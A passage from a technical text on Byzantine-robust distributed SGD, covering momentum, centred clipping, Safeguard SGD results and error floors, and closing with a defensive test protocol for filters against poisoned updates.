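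*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves a lower bound on the error this weakness causes. Let $\delta$ now be the Byzantine share of the workers, and let the loss have a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. For any rule that ignores which worker sent which gradient, there is such a problem on which the excess loss stays of the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\lambda$, however long training lasts. Such rules include medians, trimmed means, Krum, Bulyan and MDA. The formula matches the calculation above, where a bias of $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda)$ to the loss, if attackers can hide a bias of about $\sigma\sqrt\delta$. Memory of past steps helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If different workers can be Byzantine at each step, the limit applies to every method.

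With local momentum, a simple form of memory, each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. With $\mu=0.9$, the noise in honest workers' updates falls to about 23% of its original size, while a constant bias keeps its full size. An attacker must therefore reduce the bias by a factor of more than four to stay within the honest spread.

The same paper combines momentum with centred clipping, which here measures each worker's vector relative to the previous step's result. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, the combination came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even with five Byzantine workers, or 11 in the inner-product attack. These results are experimental, since the theorem for centred clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine workers and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000 that the researchers did not try to reduce.

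In centred clipping, the server broadcasts its momentum, so attackers know the point around which it clips. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) uses this to redesign the shifting and inner-product attacks to get around the clipping. LiuBei's workers have a similar problem, because the adversary sees every message and can calculate a worker's prediction from that worker's model and gradient.

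*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer history of gradients. In its method, Safeguard SGD, a reliable server adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. For each window, the server picks as a reference a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the workers, then expels any worker whose sum is too far from the reference. Over $t$ steps, honest sums drift apart in proportion to $\sqrt t$, while a constant bias adds up in proportion to $t$. If an attacker adds a bias of $0.3\sigma$ per step, then after 100 steps the noise in one worker's sum is about $10\sigma$ and the total bias is $30\sigma$. After 1,000 steps, the noise is about $32\sigma$ and the bias is $300\sigma$.

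Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent. Zeno is related to Zeno++ and also scores gradients on sample data, but it is synchronous.

| Attack | Safeguard | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 0.3 standard deviations | 92 | 21 | 22 | 33 |
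| Reversed gradient | 92 | 22 | 60 | 22 |
| Wrong labels | 92 | 32 | 83 | 92 |
| Gradient 1,000 steps old | 91 | 29 | 74 | 77 |
| Gradient times $-0.6$ | 89 | 21 | 23 | 74 |
| Gradient times $-0.7$ | 92 | 22 | 20 | 33 |

The last two attacks were designed specifically against Safeguard. At $-0.6$, the server caught no attackers and the model lost about two percentage points of accuracy. At $-0.7$, the server caught some of them and the model lost no accuracy. The attack just below the threshold was thus the most harmful, but the harm was small.

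Choosing Safeguard's thresholds requires first running the task on an honest worker. The method also assumes that all honest workers estimate the same gradient. An honest worker with unusual data deviates in the same direction at every step, like an attacker, so the server may expel it. Safeguard also needs twice the storage of Dahan and Levy's method, because it keeps two vectors per worker instead of one.

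A receiver of whole models could keep similar records by summing the differences between each sender's models and its predictions of them. It would need to restart the sums from a trustworthy reference after each exchange, because an accepted poisoned model also distorts later predictions.

### The error that remains

Momentum can remove the error due to noise, but not the one due to different data. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, calculate both for rules graded by $\kappa$, the measure that relates a rule's squared error to the honest spread. They assume that the average squared difference between an honest worker's true gradient and the honest average is at most $\zeta^2+\omega^2\|\nabla L\|^2$. As training continues, the bound on the average squared gradient approaches a floor of the order of

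$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{1-\kappa\omega^2}\ \text{ without momentum,}\qquad \frac{\kappa\zeta^2}{1-\kappa\omega^2}\ \text{ with local momentum}$$

With four Byzantine workers among 17, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is 0.44. Ignoring constant factors, the floor is then 2.0 without momentum and 0.44 with it, for $\sigma=1.9$, $\zeta=1$ and $\omega=0$. At $\omega=1.5$, the denominator reaches zero and the guarantee no longer holds. With eight Byzantine workers among 20, $\kappa$ is at least 2. The floor without momentum is then 7.2 even if all workers have the same kind of data, although no squared gradient in the running example exceeds 4.

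Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so nobody can improve these floors using $\kappa$ alone. They do this by constructing a rule that makes the largest error $\kappa$ allows at every step. A particular rule may do better, and the analysis doesn't cover methods that score updates on trusted data.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained image classifiers with 17 workers, including four Byzantine workers that used wrong labels, reversed gradients and the shifting attack. Momentum improved the results in every case, but they still fell short of those from averaging only the honest workers. When workers had very different data, the results fell short even without attackers.

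### A test protocol

The test adversary should know the threshold, the receiver's reference and the honest models. Each attack needs two comparison runs with the same random seeds, one without attackers and one without the filter. A third run should replace the attack with a random change of equal length. If only the attack does harm, the harm depends on the direction of the change, which the distance test does not measure.

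| Attack | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Frozen or mirrored model | Time since the last exchange |
| Change in one parameter | Length from 50% to 105% of the threshold, and the layer |
| Shift in all parameters | 0.2 to 1.5 honest standard deviations |
| Reversed update | Size, in small steps until rejections begin |
| Constant push in one direction | The first 50 steps only, or the whole run |
| Different models for different receivers | Which honest machines the attacker tries to separate |
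| Backdoor with a harmless test trigger | Size of the change and share of Byzantine machines |
| No attack, but rare or unusual data | How unevenly the machines share the data |

The runs have to be long enough for a small bias to show. A bias of $0.02\sigma$ takes 2,500 steps to match the noise, so a 500-step run, the length of ByzSGD's false-rejection test, would miss it. The sweep should also use small increments near the threshold, since Safeguard's result changed between $-0.6$ and $-0.7$.

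For every received model, the log should record:

- the sender, the decision and the distance as a fraction of the threshold
- the largest difference in any one parameter, divided by that parameter's honest spread
- the inner product of the true gradient, estimated on trusted data, with the change from the receiver's current model to the received one
- the running sum of differences from the prediction, separately for each sender

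The test should also record, at regular intervals, the distance between honest machines, the accuracy for each class and the success rate of the test trigger. Overall accuracy can hide the loss of rare classes. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, 16 honest machines trained on digits where each class was half as common as the one before. Krum and the two kinds of median learned only the two most common digits and still reached about 75% overall accuracy.

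| Sign in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One sender's models are always just below the threshold | An attack tuned to the filter |
| One sender's running sum grows in proportion to $t$ | A constant bias, or an honest machine with unusual data |
| The inner product is repeatedly positive | Accepted models move uphill |
| The loss levels off early, with no extra rejections | Small pushes that add up |
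| Accuracy is normal, but the trigger works more often than in the run without attackers | A backdoor that passes the filter |
| One receiver rejects every sender but one | A poisoned reference |
| Without an attack, rejections concentrate on a few senders and accuracy falls on rare classes | Rejection of honest models with unusual data |

If a sender's running sum grows in proportion to $t$, the receiver should investigate before excluding the sender. It can help to test the sender's models on the kind of data the sender claims to hold. An honest sender's model should do better on that data than the receiver's own, but a backdoored model could also pass this test.
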